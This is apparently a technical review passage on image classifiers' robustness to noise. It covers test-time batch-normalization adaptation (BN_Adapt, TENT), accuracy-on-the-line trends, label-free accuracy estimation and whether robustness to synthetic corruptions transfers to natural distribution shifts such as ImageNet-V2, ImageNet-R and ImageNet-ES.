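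Replacing the activation function (the simple nonlinear step that each unit applies) with a smoother one made CLIP's ResNet-50 less sensitive to high frequencies. At the smoothest setting, after fine-tuning, its high-frequency sensitivity fell 35%, from 2.06 to 1.33, while its low-frequency sensitivity barely changed, from 3.28 to 3.22. A vision transformer showed the same pattern when some of its normalization weights were scaled down, although its low-frequency sensitivity also declined. The ResNet-101's results were less regular, and at one intermediate setting its high-frequency sensitivity was higher than at the start.

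If the frequency account is right, such adjustments should change accuracy under Gaussian noise without any noise in the training data, so two networks fine-tuned from the same weights to the same clean accuracy could again differ under noise. Ford and colleagues' link would suggest that the smoother networks are also harder to attack. Chang and colleagues found that stronger simplicity bias helped with shifted test data and against attacks computed on a different network, but that more complex networks held up better against attacks computed directly on them. Lower sensitivity to high frequencies does not guarantee a more distant decision boundary in every direction, and an attacker with access to the network will look for the direction in which the boundary is nearest.

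## Updating normalization statistics at test time

Noise training and smoother activation functions change a network before use, but a network can also be changed during use, with only the unlabelled noisy images it has to classify. The most common methods adjust a small set of numbers in the batch normalization layers. They raise accuracy under noise considerably, and they also restore a linear relationship between clean and noisy accuracy across networks whose results were widely scattered.

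### Batch normalization under noise

Each layer of a convolutional network computes a set of channels. A channel is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one filter responds at each position in the picture. Batch normalization rescales every channel, which speeds up training. It replaces a response z with

z′ = γ·(z − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learns for that channel.

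During training, a batch normalization layer computes each channel's mean μ and standard deviation σ from the current batch of images and keeps a running average of both. At test time it uses the stored averages, so the predicted label for one image does not depend on the other images in the batch. But the stored averages come from clean images, and noise changes μ and σ for many channels.

For example, the output of a filter that subtracts each pixel from its neighbour might have a standard deviation of 0.05 on clean pictures. Gaussian noise at severity 5 of CIFAR-10-C has a standard deviation of 0.10 and affects each pixel independently, so it adds 0.02 to the variance of the difference and raises the standard deviation to 0.15. The normalization layer still divides by 0.05, so the responses are three times too large. A filter that averages the two pixels might have a standard deviation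 of 0.25 on clean pictures, which the noise raises only to 0.26. The next layer then receives fine-detail channels that are mostly noise, at three times their usual strength, and coarse channels at nearly normal strength.

Noise also shifts the means. Most networks set negative responses to zero after normalization. If the responses follow a normal distribution around zero, their average after this step is 0.40 times the standard deviation they had before it, so raising that standard deviation from 1 to 3 raises the average from 0.40 to 1.20. The increase is similar for every noisy picture, whatever it shows, so it can push all of them towards the same categories. This may be why Geirhos and colleagues' network answered "bottle" to almost everything under strong noise, though that is a guess.

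### Recomputing the statistics

The simplest remedy is to compute μ and σ from the noisy test pictures and leave all the weights alone. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tested this on ImageNet-C, and later papers call it BN_Adapt. Since a few pictures give unreliable estimates, they mix the new statistics with the stored ones:

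μ = (N·μₛ + n·μₜ)/(N + n),  σ² = (N·σₛ² + n·σₜ²)/(N + n).

Here μₛ and σₛ are the stored values, μₜ and σₜ are computed from the n test pictures, and N is the number of pictures the stored values count as. The network uses only the test values when N = 0 and almost only the stored values when N is very large.

In the example above, the layer now divides the difference by 0.15, which returns the channel to its normal strength, but eight ninths of its variance is still noise. BN_Adapt scales down the noisy channels relative to the others, but it can't recover the detail that the noise hides.

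The two-value example from the covariance argument shows how much this can help. Suppose the classifier that is best on clean data normalizes both values before weighting them. Isotropic noise lowers its accuracy from 92.1% to 64.9%, and recomputing the statistics raises it to 75.7%, because the noisy second value then counts for less. Classifier B uses only the second value, so rescaling that value changes none of its decisions, and its accuracy stays at 57.8%.

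Schneider and colleagues found large gains for real networks. The table shows accuracy averaged over all of ImageNet-C for an ordinary ResNet-50 and three that had special training.

| ResNet-50 training | Stored statistics | Adapted on 8 pictures | Adapted on 4,096 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2% | 48.6% | 50.7% |
| Rusak and colleagues' learned noise | 50.4% | 56.1% | 58.0% |
| AugMix | 48.3% | 56.3% | 59.8% |
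| DeepAugment with AugMix | 58.1% | 62.2% | 64.5% |

The ordinary network gains 11.5 points and the noise-trained one 7.6. The noise-trained network probably gains less because its stored statistics already include some noisy pictures. All 25 ImageNet networks in a standard software library also improved. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) independently got a similar result in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, where a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 39.2% to 48.7% after adapting on about 32 pictures.

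Updating the normalization statistics with even one test image helps a little if the stored statistics keep most of the weight (N = 16). Without the stored statistics, the network needs about eight test images to outperform the unadapted network, and the gains level off after 16 to 32 images.

The method depends on the pictures in a batch sharing a corruption. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together, adaptation lowered the error rate only from 61.1% to 60.9%. The method therefore suits a factory camera with a faulty sensor better than a service that classifies pictures from thousands of phones. Comparing an adapted network's score with ordinary benchmark scores is also uneven, because the adapted network gets many pictures with the same corruption before it makes a prediction.

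### Minimizing entropy as well

TENT, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Tent*, also changes γ and β. It needs a training signal that doesn't use labels, and takes the entropy of the network's predictions:

H = −Σ p(c)·ln p(c),

where p(c) is the probability that the network assigns to category c. Entropy measures uncertainty. With ten categories it is 2.30 when all are equally likely, and 0.54 when one has 90% and the others share the rest. On corrupted pictures, Wang and colleagues found that predictions with lower entropy are more often right.

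For each batch of test pictures, TENT does the following:

1. It computes μ and σ from the batch and ignores the stored values.
2. It classifies the pictures.
3. It calculates how the average entropy of the predictions would change with each γ and β, and moves them all a small step in the direction that lowers it.

The step affects only the next batch, and all weights other than γ and β stay fixed. These two sets of values make up less than 1% of a network's parameters, which limits how far the network can drift from its training.

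Wang and colleagues' unadapted network averaged 59.2% accuracy over the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C at severity 5. Updating the normalization statistics alone raised this to 82.7%, and TENT raised it to 85.7%, so most of TENT's gain came from updating the statistics. On ImageNet-C, accuracy was 50.1% with updated statistics and 56.0% with TENT. Rusak and colleagues' noise-trained network averaged 49.8% on ImageNet-C but beat TENT on the noise corruptions.

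Low entropy doesn't guarantee correct answers. A network that puts every picture in the same category with full confidence has zero entropy. Wang and colleagues rely on the whole batch sharing γ and β to prevent this, but TENT can still make a network worse. When a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on photographed house numbers, TENT raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Xiao and Snoek warn in the survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) that errors can accumulate as a network keeps adapting to its own predictions.

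### The trend after adaptation

Kim and colleagues found that adaptation greatly tightens the trend between clean and noisy accuracy. Higher accuracy under noise does not guarantee this, because adaptation could help some networks much more than others and leave the points as scattered as before.

They tested seven adaptation methods, including BN_Adapt and TENT, on nine shifts. Three were the corruption benchmarks CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C (the same corruptions on a 100-category version of CIFAR) and ImageNet-C. The others were CIFAR-10.1, ImageNet-V2, a set of drawings and other artistic renditions, and one set each of tissue, wildlife and satellite images. The networks included more than 30 convolutional and transformer designs. All the corruption experiments used severity 5, so the 10% to 50% range for networks with 92% to 95% clean accuracy comes from the strongest noise in CIFAR-10-C.

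On CIFAR-10-C Gaussian noise, R² between clean and corrupted accuracy rose to 0.99 with BN_Adapt and to 1.0, after rounding, with TENT. Kim and colleagues are inconsistent about the values before adaptation. Their introduction gives an R² of 0.39 for accuracy and 0.18 for agreement between pairs of networks, but their later table of normalization types swaps the two. The introduction is probably right, since its value for accuracy is close to Miller and colleagues' 0.44. Accuracy also has a higher R² than agreement on the tissue images of Camelyon17, both in Kim and colleagues' study (0.33 against 0.15) and in Baek and colleagues' earlier one. With either starting value, the scatter around the line is at first larger than the spread the line explains, and it falls to about a tenth of that spread.

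Kim and colleagues adapted networks with different learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of steps, and these also fell on one line. A developer can therefore choose these settings by clean accuracy, without labelled noisy images. On CIFAR-10-C, networks chosen this way came within 0.4 points of the best available accuracy on average. On ImageNet-C they were 4 points short, and nearly 10 when only the learning rate varied, because networks with very small learning rates fell off the line.

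These plots use the clean accuracy of the adapted network. After each update on a noisy batch, Kim and colleagues tested the network on a noisy batch and on a clean one. A developer who wants to use the restored trend must therefore adapt each network before measuring its clean accuracy. The plots do not show how well the original clean accuracy predicts the adapted accuracy under noise.

Corrupted accuracy can be poor even when it closely follows clean accuracy. On ImageNet-C shot noise, the two differ by about 40 percentage points after adaptation, although the networks' results lie close to a line. One can then use clean accuracy to pick the best network for noisy images, but that network may still be too inaccurate to use. On CIFAR-10.1, ImageNet-V2 and two other shifts where the trend was already tight, adaptation did not improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it, but the trend stayed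 tight.

### Alignment in the last feature layer

Kim and colleagues explain the restored trend with Miller and colleagues' theorem, under which linear classifiers follow an exact line if the shift only rescales the category means and covariances. Gaussian noise violates this condition in the pixels. But the last step of a network is a linear classifier applied to the features of the last hidden layer, so the condition could hold for those features.

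They computed the mean and covariance of these features for each category, on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and on pictures with Gaussian noise. They then compared the clean and noisy statistics using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. In unadapted networks, the average similarity was 0.69 for the means and 0.75 for the covariances. BN_Adapt raised these to 0.99 and 0.97, and TENT gave almost the same values. The similarity also varied much less between network designs, with the standard deviation for the means falling from 0.175 to 0.007.

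The theorem also gives the slope of the line as α/γ, where α is the change in the scale of the means and γ is the change in the scale of the standard deviations (this γ is unrelated to the one in batch normalization). From the measured features, Kim and colleagues predicted a slope of 0.751 for BN_Adapt, and the fitted line had a slope of 0.758. For TENT, they predicted 0.753 and measured 0.778. The largest difference was for networks saved at different points of their training, with 0.782 predicted and 0.838 measured.

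The agreement is good evidence that alignment matters, but the explanation is incomplete, and Kim and colleagues don't claim otherwise. The theorem covers classifiers that all use the same features, whereas each network has its own. Different networks can share a line only if α/γ is about the same in all of them. The standard deviation of α/γ across designs was 0.075, which for networks with 95% clean accuracy corresponds to predicted accuracies from about 87% to 91% under noise.

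The theorem also requires the line to pass through the origin, but the comparison covers only the slope. If the line did pass through the origin, a network with 94.8% clean accuracy would score about 89% under the noise. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) reports that WideResNet-28-10, a widely used network, scored 72% with BN_Adapt under Gaussian noise at severity 5. *Tent Example* (2021) lists the network's clean accuracy as 94.78%. Part of the difference could come from lower clean accuracy after adaptation, but the line for real networks probably also has a negative intercept.

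This is clearer on ImageNet-C, where a 40-point gap means that a network with 76% clean accuracy scores 36% under noise. A line through the origin cannot map an accuracy above 50% to one below 50%. The theorem covers only two categories, so it gives no reason to expect the same intercept with a thousand.

### How much of the scatter comes from batch normalization

Network designers choose whether to use batch normalization, so some of the scatter under noise may come from the networks rather than the noise. Kim and colleagues tested this by training the same designs without normalization layers, and again with layer normalization, which computes its statistics from each image separately and stores none. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10-C Gaussian noise, with the R² values as published.

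| Networks | Similarity of means | Similarity of covariances | R², accuracy | R², agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization, stored statistics | 0.691 | 0.750 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| No normalization | 0.794 | 0.778 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Layer normalization | 0.935 | 0.854 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Batch normalization with BN_Adapt | 0.988 | 0.972 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

If the introduction gives the correct values for batch normalization, the two R² columns may be swapped in every row. The R² for accuracy would then be 0.39 with batch normalization, 0.71 without normalization and 0.86 with layer normalization. The order is the same whether or not the columns are swapped, and it matches the order of the similarities.

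The noise is identical in all four rows, so a good part of the scatter comes from how the networks handle it. In the printed accuracy column, the ratio of the scatter to the spread that the line accounts for is 2.1 with batch normalization, 1.6 without normalization and 0.9 with layer normalization. On the other reading, the ratios are 1.3, 0.6 and 0.4. Stored statistics therefore loosen the trend, but they are only part of the cause, because networks that store none still scatter far more than adapted ones.

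Networks without normalization are harder to train, so their clean accuracies could span a wider range, which may explain some of the difference in R². Kim and colleagues do not report those ranges.

Schneider and colleagues found the same order for accuracy. On Hendrycks and Dietterich's scale, where AlexNet's error is 100%, a ResNet-50 with batch normalization had an error of 76.7% on ImageNet-C, and two versions without it had errors of 72.0% and 72.4%. BN_Adapt lowered the batch-normalized network's error to 62.2%. Both groups suggest that batch normalization concentrates a corruption's effect in its statistics, where one can correct it, while networks without batch normalization spread the effect over all their weights, where it does less damage but is harder to remove.

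The restored trend suggests that most networks with equal clean accuracy retain similar amounts of useful information about noisy pictures and differ in how badly their stored statistics distort it. If the networks scattered mainly because noise destroyed information that some of them relied on, new statistics could not bring them back onto a line, just as they cannot help classifier B. Distortion by stored statistics is compatible with the covariance explanation, because a network that relies heavily on fine detail should have more distorted statistics. Correcting only the final classifier, as T3A does, is less effective and gave an R² of 0.80 for accuracy.

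### Estimating accuracy without labels

When the trend is tight, Baek and colleagues' agreement method can estimate a network's accuracy on noisy pictures that nobody has labelled.

Suppose two networks agree on 90% of clean pictures and 70% of noisy ones, and another pair agrees on 95% and 79%. On the probit scale, the line through these two pairs of values has a slope of 0.78 and an intercept of −0.47. A network with 93% clean accuracy should then score about 75% on the noisy pictures. In practice, one fits the line to all pairs in a collection of networks. Baek and colleagues call this version ALine-S.

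A second version, ALine-D, also uses the agreement of the particular network with the others. For networks h and h′, write A for the probit of accuracy and G for the probit of their agreement. If both follow a line with slope a, then

½(A_noisy(h) + A_noisy(h′)) = G_noisy + a·(½(A_clean(h) + A_clean(h′)) − G_clean).

Every term on the right-hand side can be measured without labels for the noisy images. Each pair of networks gives one equation, so three or more networks give enough equations to solve for the accuracy of each. On Camelyon17, where the trend is loose, ALine-D had an average error of 5.5 points, compared with 8.3 for ALine-S.

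The networks need not be independent, so a developer with only one can use copies of it saved every few passes through its training data. Such copies gave an average error of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1. The method works only for neural networks. Random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers lie on the same accuracy line as neural networks under fog, but their agreement follows a different line.

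Baek and colleagues also repeated Miller and colleagues' comparison and found that agreement, like accuracy, follows a line more closely under covariance-matched noise than under isotropic noise. On CIFAR-10-C Gaussian noise, Kim and colleagues report in their results section that the method's error fell from 10.76 points to 2.34 after adaptation, though their introduction gives the error before adaptation as 11.99. Five percent of the clean test images were enough to estimate the line almost as well as all of them.

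TENT cut ALine-D's average error across all corruptions from 5.87 points to 0.77 on CIFAR-10-C, but only from 5.95 to 4.57 on ImageNet-C, where BN_Adapt raised it to 6.09. A simpler method did better on ImageNet-C for unadapted networks, with an error of 3.95 points. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of clean pictures above it equals the network's clean accuracy, then uses the share of shifted pictures above that threshold as the accuracy estimate. Estimating accuracy from average confidence is risky after entropy minimization, which makes the network more confident whether or not it is right. For ETA, a variant of TENT that skips unreliable pictures, that estimate was off by 34 points on ImageNet-C.

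Other methods of predicting a network's error need only that one network. Schneider and colleagues found that the distance between a network's stored statistics and those of the corrupted pictures predicts its error. Within a single corruption, a line fitted to this distance was accurate to within 1 or 2 points. When they fitted the line on a related corruption, such as speckle noise for the other noise types, its predictions were off by 5 to 15 points. Xiao and Snoek's survey also describes AETTA, which compares a network's predictions with those it makes when some of its units are randomly switched off.

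### Where adaptation helps and where it harms

Averages over a benchmark can hide conditions in which adaptation lowers accuracy. In August 2026, Guha Majumdar and Saha tested BN_Adapt, TENT and EATA (ETA plus a penalty on large changes) on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. They used batches of 200 images and restarted from the original network for each combination. The table gives the average gain over the unadapted network in percentage points.

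| Corruption family | BN_Adapt | TENT |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 25.9 | 28.0 |
| Blur | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Digital | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Weather | 4.6 | 5.1 |

New statistics help most on noise, which has some of the loosest trends, and least on the weather corruptions, which all have tight trends. The unadapted network's lowest accuracy was 27.1%, on impulse noise at severity 5. BN_Adapt raised this to 63.7% and TENT to 67.0%.

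Each method lowered accuracy in six or seven of the 75 combinations, all of them mild: brightness at severities 1 to 3, fog at severity 1 (and 2 for some methods), and contrast and defocus blur at severity 1. The unadapted network already scored 90% or more on these pictures, so its stored statistics must have been nearly right, and replacing them with estimates from 200 pictures mostly added error. The losses were small. At brightness severity 1, BN_Adapt lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and TENT by 1.1.

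Developers can reduce such losses with larger batches. Across six corruptions at severities 3 and 5, BN_Adapt's accuracy rose from 82.3% with 32 images per batch to 83.4% with 128 and 83.6% with 512. TENT's accuracy peaked at 128, possibly because larger batches mean fewer updates for the same number of images, though Guha Majumdar and Saha did not test this separately.

They also ran the methods on 256 batches of changing corruptions without resetting the network, and found no sign of the error accumulation that Xiao and Snoek describe. TENT scored 74.4% on the first round of Gaussian noise and 76.4% on the second.

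EATA behaved almost exactly like BN_Adapt, with an average difference of 0.09 points. Guha Majumdar and Saha attribute this to EATA's filter, which skips pictures whose predictions are uncertain or redundant. Their settings probably explain the result, because the filter skipped any picture whose output had a cosine similarity above 0.05 to the running average of earlier outputs. With ten categories, a fully confident prediction has a similarity of about 0.32 to an even mixture of all ten, so the filter would skip nearly every picture once the average covered most categories.

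The study used only one network, so it cannot show whether adaptation changes how networks rank in mild conditions. Kim and colleagues tested many networks, but only at severity 5, where the stored statistics are furthest from correct.

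## Whether robustness to noise carries over to natural shifts

Noise training and test-time adaptation raise accuracy on pictures to which a researcher has added noise, but that doesn't show whether they help when the pictures come from another place or another camera. A first guess follows from the covariance argument. In the two-value example, classifiers A and B have equal clean accuracy, but B relies on a direction in which pictures hardly vary. New photographs of the same quality add no variance in that direction, so A has no advantage on them. Poor light does add variance there, so A should do better on photographs taken in it.

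### Seven natural shifts and 204 networks

Taori and colleagues ran the largest test of this question, evaluating 204 ImageNet networks under 213 test conditions. Some were standard networks, 86 used a measure meant to increase robustness, such as adversarial training or special augmentation, and most of the rest were trained on extra data.

The study covers seven natural shifts. Two are ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet. Two more use single "anchor" frames from the video collections ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. Another two use the same videos but count a network as right only if it also gets up to 20 similar neighbouring frames right. The last is ImageNet-A, which consists of pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong.

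For each shift, Taori and colleagues measured each network's effective robustness, which is how far it lies above the standard networks' trend line. They computed clean accuracy only on the ImageNet categories in the shifted set, so that both accuracies refer to the same task. The trend line's R² was 1.00 for ImageNet-V2, 0.95 for ObjectNet and the ImageNet-Vid-Robust anchor frames, and 0.83 for the YTBB-Robust anchor frames. For the neighbouring-frame tests, they used accuracy on the anchor frames instead of clean accuracy.

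They then dropped the standard networks, whose effective robustness is close to zero by construction, and compared the other networks' effective robustness on each natural shift with their average robustness across all corruption types. The correlation was 0.61 for the ImageNet-Vid-Robust anchor frames, 0.52 for the YTBB-Robust anchor frames, 0.24 for ImageNet-V2 and −0.01 for ObjectNet. They saw no correlation for ImageNet-A. They concluded that current measures of synthetic robustness predict natural robustness weakly at best.

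Gu and colleagues had earlier reported much stronger links, with correlations near 0.95 between accuracy on video frames and accuracy under colour corruptions. Taori and colleagues attribute much of this to clean accuracy, which raises both numbers. One of their networks, trained on pictures with altered colour saturation, lost only 1% of its accuracy when they changed the saturation of the test pictures, while an ordinary network lost 12%. On video frames, the first network lost 18% and the second 19%.

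The results for single networks are easier to interpret than the correlations. The table lists ResNet-50s from the study, with corrupted accuracy averaged over all corruptions.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 42.1% | −0.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 73.0% | 45.6% | 0.2 |
| Noise, contrast, motion blur and JPEG | 72.7% | 51.8% | 0.1 |
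| AugMix | 77.5% | 50.8% | −0.5 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | −0.1 |

DeepAugment with AugMix gains 16 points under corruption but stays on the ImageNet-V2 line. Networks trained on noise also stay close to it. The testbed includes four ResNet-50s trained for randomized smoothing, a defence against attacks that adds Gaussian noise to the training pictures, with standard deviations of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. As the noise increases, clean accuracy falls from 75.7% to 53.1%, but effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 stays between 0.0 and 0.3 points.

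Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 ranges only from about −1.4 to 2.1 points across the whole testbed, so even a perfect correlation with noise robustness would matter little in practice. This narrow range also makes ImageNet-V2 a poor dataset for detecting benefits from any intervention.

Taori and colleagues acknowledge that an average over all corruptions can hide one that matters. The 86 robust networks also come from far fewer methods, and many are variants of one method, such as the same adversarial training at several strengths. A correlation across them therefore partly depends on which methods the testbed happened to include.

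### Noise compared with other corruptions

In an appendix, Taori and colleagues split the average by corruption type. The table gives some of the resulting correlations, all computed with the published, compressed ImageNet-C files. "Frames" means the anchor frames, and "neighbours" means the neighbouring-frame tests.

| Corruption | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet | Vid frames | YTBB frames | Vid neighbours | YTBB neighbours |
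|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Shot noise | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Impulse noise | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Defocus blur | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.64 | −0.60 |

Robustness to noise is among the worst predictors of robustness on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet. It is one of the better predictors for neighbouring video frames, but that result probably has little to do with noise itself. Adversarially trained networks have high effective robustness on the neighbouring-frame tests, averaging 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. For their clean accuracy, they also do well under noise and badly under fog. A cluster of such networks would produce both the positive correlations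 for noise and the negative ones for fog. These networks are still not a good choice for video, because they start from lower accuracy. Among ResNet-50s, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the ImageNet-Vid-Robust neighbouring frames by 8.5 points on average.

Results were more promising on the anchor frames of YTBB-Robust, where training a ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise gave 3.6 points of effective robustness and raised its accuracy by 4.0 points. Training on JPEG compression gave larger gains of 5.4 and 6.3 points, perhaps because online video is heavily compressed. Taori and colleagues do not explain the result and note that it does not recur on the other shifts.

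Small choices can change these correlations a great deal. For ObjectNet, the correlation with brightness is 0.48 with the published files and 0.11 with the corruption generated in memory. With 38 corruption types and seven shifts, some high values will appear by chance. No single corruption predicted all the natural shifts. Networks trained on brightness or defocus blur, which were among the best predictors, had no substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet.

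### Blurry photographs and artistic renditions

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, set out to refute the claim that robustness interventions cannot help with natural shifts. They collected new test sets, two of which bear on image corruption. Real Blurry Images contains 1,000 blurred photographs in 100 ImageNet categories, found by searching Flickr for a category name plus "blurry". ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects in 200 categories.

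The table gives accuracies from the paper's supplement. Hendrycks and colleagues report noise results as errors relative to AlexNet's, converted here to accuracy.

| Network | Clean | Gaussian noise | Real blur | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 29% | 41.3% | 36.1% |
| with speckle noise training | 75.8% | 55% | 43.1% | 37.9% |
| with AugMix | 77.5% | 41% | 45.6% | 41.1% |
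| with DeepAugment | 76.7% | 57% | 45.8% | 42.2% |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 59% | 48.3% | 46.8% |
| ResNet-152, ordinary training | 78.3% | 35% | 45.7% | 41.3% |

DeepAugment with AugMix raises accuracy by 7 points on real blur and by nearly 11 on ImageNet-R without any gain in clean accuracy, so some gains on synthetic corruptions do accompany gains on natural shifts. Taori and colleagues confirmed this when they added ImageNet-R to their testbed and measured 10.2 points of effective robustness for the same ResNet-50. The correlation between corruption robustness and effective robustness on ImageNet-R was 0.35 over all non-standard networks and 0.76 among "other robustness intervention" models, a group that excludes adversarially trained models and those trained on extra data.

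Robustness to noise does not explain these gains. Speckle noise training and DeepAugment with AugMix give the same clean accuracy and differ by only 4 points under Gaussian noise, but by 9 points on ImageNet-R. Speckle training adds 26 points under noise but less than 2 on each natural set. The larger ResNet-152, with ordinary training, gains only 6 points under noise but beats the speckle-trained network on both natural sets.

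For blur, the link between the synthetic and the natural version is much closer. The supplement gives each network's average error on the four ImageNet-C blurs. Across eight versions of ResNet-50 (the five in the table and three with other changes), this error has a correlation of 0.96 with error on real blur, compared with 0.72 for Gaussian noise error. Including a ninth version, which was trained adversarially and does badly on everything, changes the correlations to 0.88 and 0.82. These are few networks, and the correlations don't control for clean accuracy. But clean accuracy cannot have produced the pattern, because the best network on real blur has slightly lower clean accuracy than the ordinary ResNet-50.

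Speckle training lowered the average error on the synthetic blurs by 3 points and the error on real blur by 1.8 points, which is about what one would expect given the small gain on synthetic blur. With only 1,000 photographs, though, the standard error of each accuracy is about 1.6 points, so the gain on real blur could be close to zero or twice as large.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps with changes in texture and local image statistics but not with changes of place. On photographs of shop fronts, all the augmentation methods performed about equally, and error rates roughly doubled when the photographs came from France instead of North America. On clothing photographs with changes of viewpoint, size or zoom, no method helped markedly. Their disagreement with Taori and colleagues is therefore mostly about which natural shifts to count. DeepAugment has no effective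 robustness on ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet, so researchers who tested only those datasets would conclude that it is useless outside the synthetic benchmarks.

### Choosing corruptions that predict natural shifts

If some corruptions predict natural shifts better than others, a better selection might make the benchmark more useful. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, sorted 40 corruptions into groups by how much training on one helps with another. Let R₁(m) be network m's accuracy under corruption 1 divided by its clean accuracy, and R₂(m) the same for corruption 2. Network m₁ trains on corruption 1, m₂ on corruption 2, and s on clean pictures only. The overlap of the two corruptions is

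O = max{0, ½·[(R₂(m₁) − R₂(s)) / (R₂(m₂) − R₂(s)) + (R₁(m₂) − R₁(s)) / (R₁(m₁) − R₁(s))]}.

Suppose training on corruption 2 raises R₂ from 0.4 to 0.8, and training on corruption 1 raises it from 0.4 to 0.6. Training on corruption 1 then gives half of the possible gain, so the first fraction is 0.5. Clustering the corruptions by overlap gave six groups, most of them recognizable, such as blurs, lighting changes, colour distortions and fine-grained artifacts. Across 21 networks, the accuracy losses under two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 if the corruptions came from the same group and 0.10 if they came from different groups.

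Laugros and colleagues then assembled thousands of random benchmarks and correlated the networks' average loss on each with their loss on natural shifts. With six corruptions per benchmark, the average correlation for ObjectNet was 0.70 when the corruptions came from two groups, 0.73 with three groups and 0.76 with all six. For ImageNet-V2 it rose from 0.69 to 0.75. The correlation was therefore higher when the corruptions were more varied, and a benchmark of noise alone would have little variety.

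These values are far above those of Taori and colleagues, but Laugros and colleagues measure the plain loss of accuracy, which does not correct for the trend. They state that their networks have comparable clean accuracies, but the networks range from ResNet-18 to a large ResNeXt pretrained on Instagram pictures. In Taori and colleagues' tables, networks of these two kinds have clean accuracies of 70% and 84%. Larger and better networks tend to lose less accuracy under most shifts, which alone would make the losses correlate.

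### Photographs from a real camera

These studies include naturally blurry photographs but no naturally noisy ones, although Hendrycks and Dietterich based their synthetic noises on physical ones. A camera in a dark room gathers few photons, and a high ISO setting amplifies the weak signal along with its noise. The resulting photographs are a natural shift that resembles the synthetic corruption.

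ImageNet-ES comes closest to testing this. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Eunsu Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a dark room and photographed them under controlled settings. For each of the 1,000 pictures in the test set, they took 27 photographs, one for every combination of three ISO values (250, 2,000 and 16,000), three shutter speeds (1/4, 1/60 and 1/1000 of a second) and three apertures, plus five with automatic exposure. They did this once with the ceiling lamps on and once with them off.

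Baek, Park and colleagues used ImageNet-ES to test whether synthetic augmentation helps with camera effects. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in several ways and measured its accuracy on matching parts of ImageNet-C and ImageNet-ES.

| Fine-tuning data | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| with DeepAugment, AugMix and simple colour changes | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
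| with half the pictures from the camera | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| with both | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

Synthetic augmentation added 6 points on ImageNet-C and nothing on the camera pictures in ImageNet-ES. Training on camera pictures added 6 points on ImageNet-ES and less than 1 on ImageNet-C. The training and test pictures came from the same screen, room and camera, so some of the gain on ImageNet-ES may be specific to that set-up.

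A second experiment in the same paper is evidence for the opposite. Without any fine-tuning, a published ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix scored 61.4% over all manual settings, 11 points above the ordinary ResNet-50. With automatic exposure it scored 53.3%, against 32.2% for the ordinary one. The paper lists the robust network as pretrained on a larger dataset, ImageNet-21K, which may account for some of the gain. The fine-tuning experiment used only the 1,000 original pictures that the validation part is based on, which may be too few for augmentation to change a network much, so it is only weak evidence that robustness to synthetic corruptions doesn't help with cameras.

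The second experiment covers eleven networks. These are the seven that had no web-scale pretraining:

| Network | Clean | Automatic exposure | All manual settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 87.0% | 53.3% | 61.4% | 84.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 87.6% | 41.1% | 54.3% | 83.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
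| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.3% | 62.0% | 66.2% | 86.8% |
| SwinV2-T | 90.7% | 54.2% | 63.1% | 86.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 89.0% |

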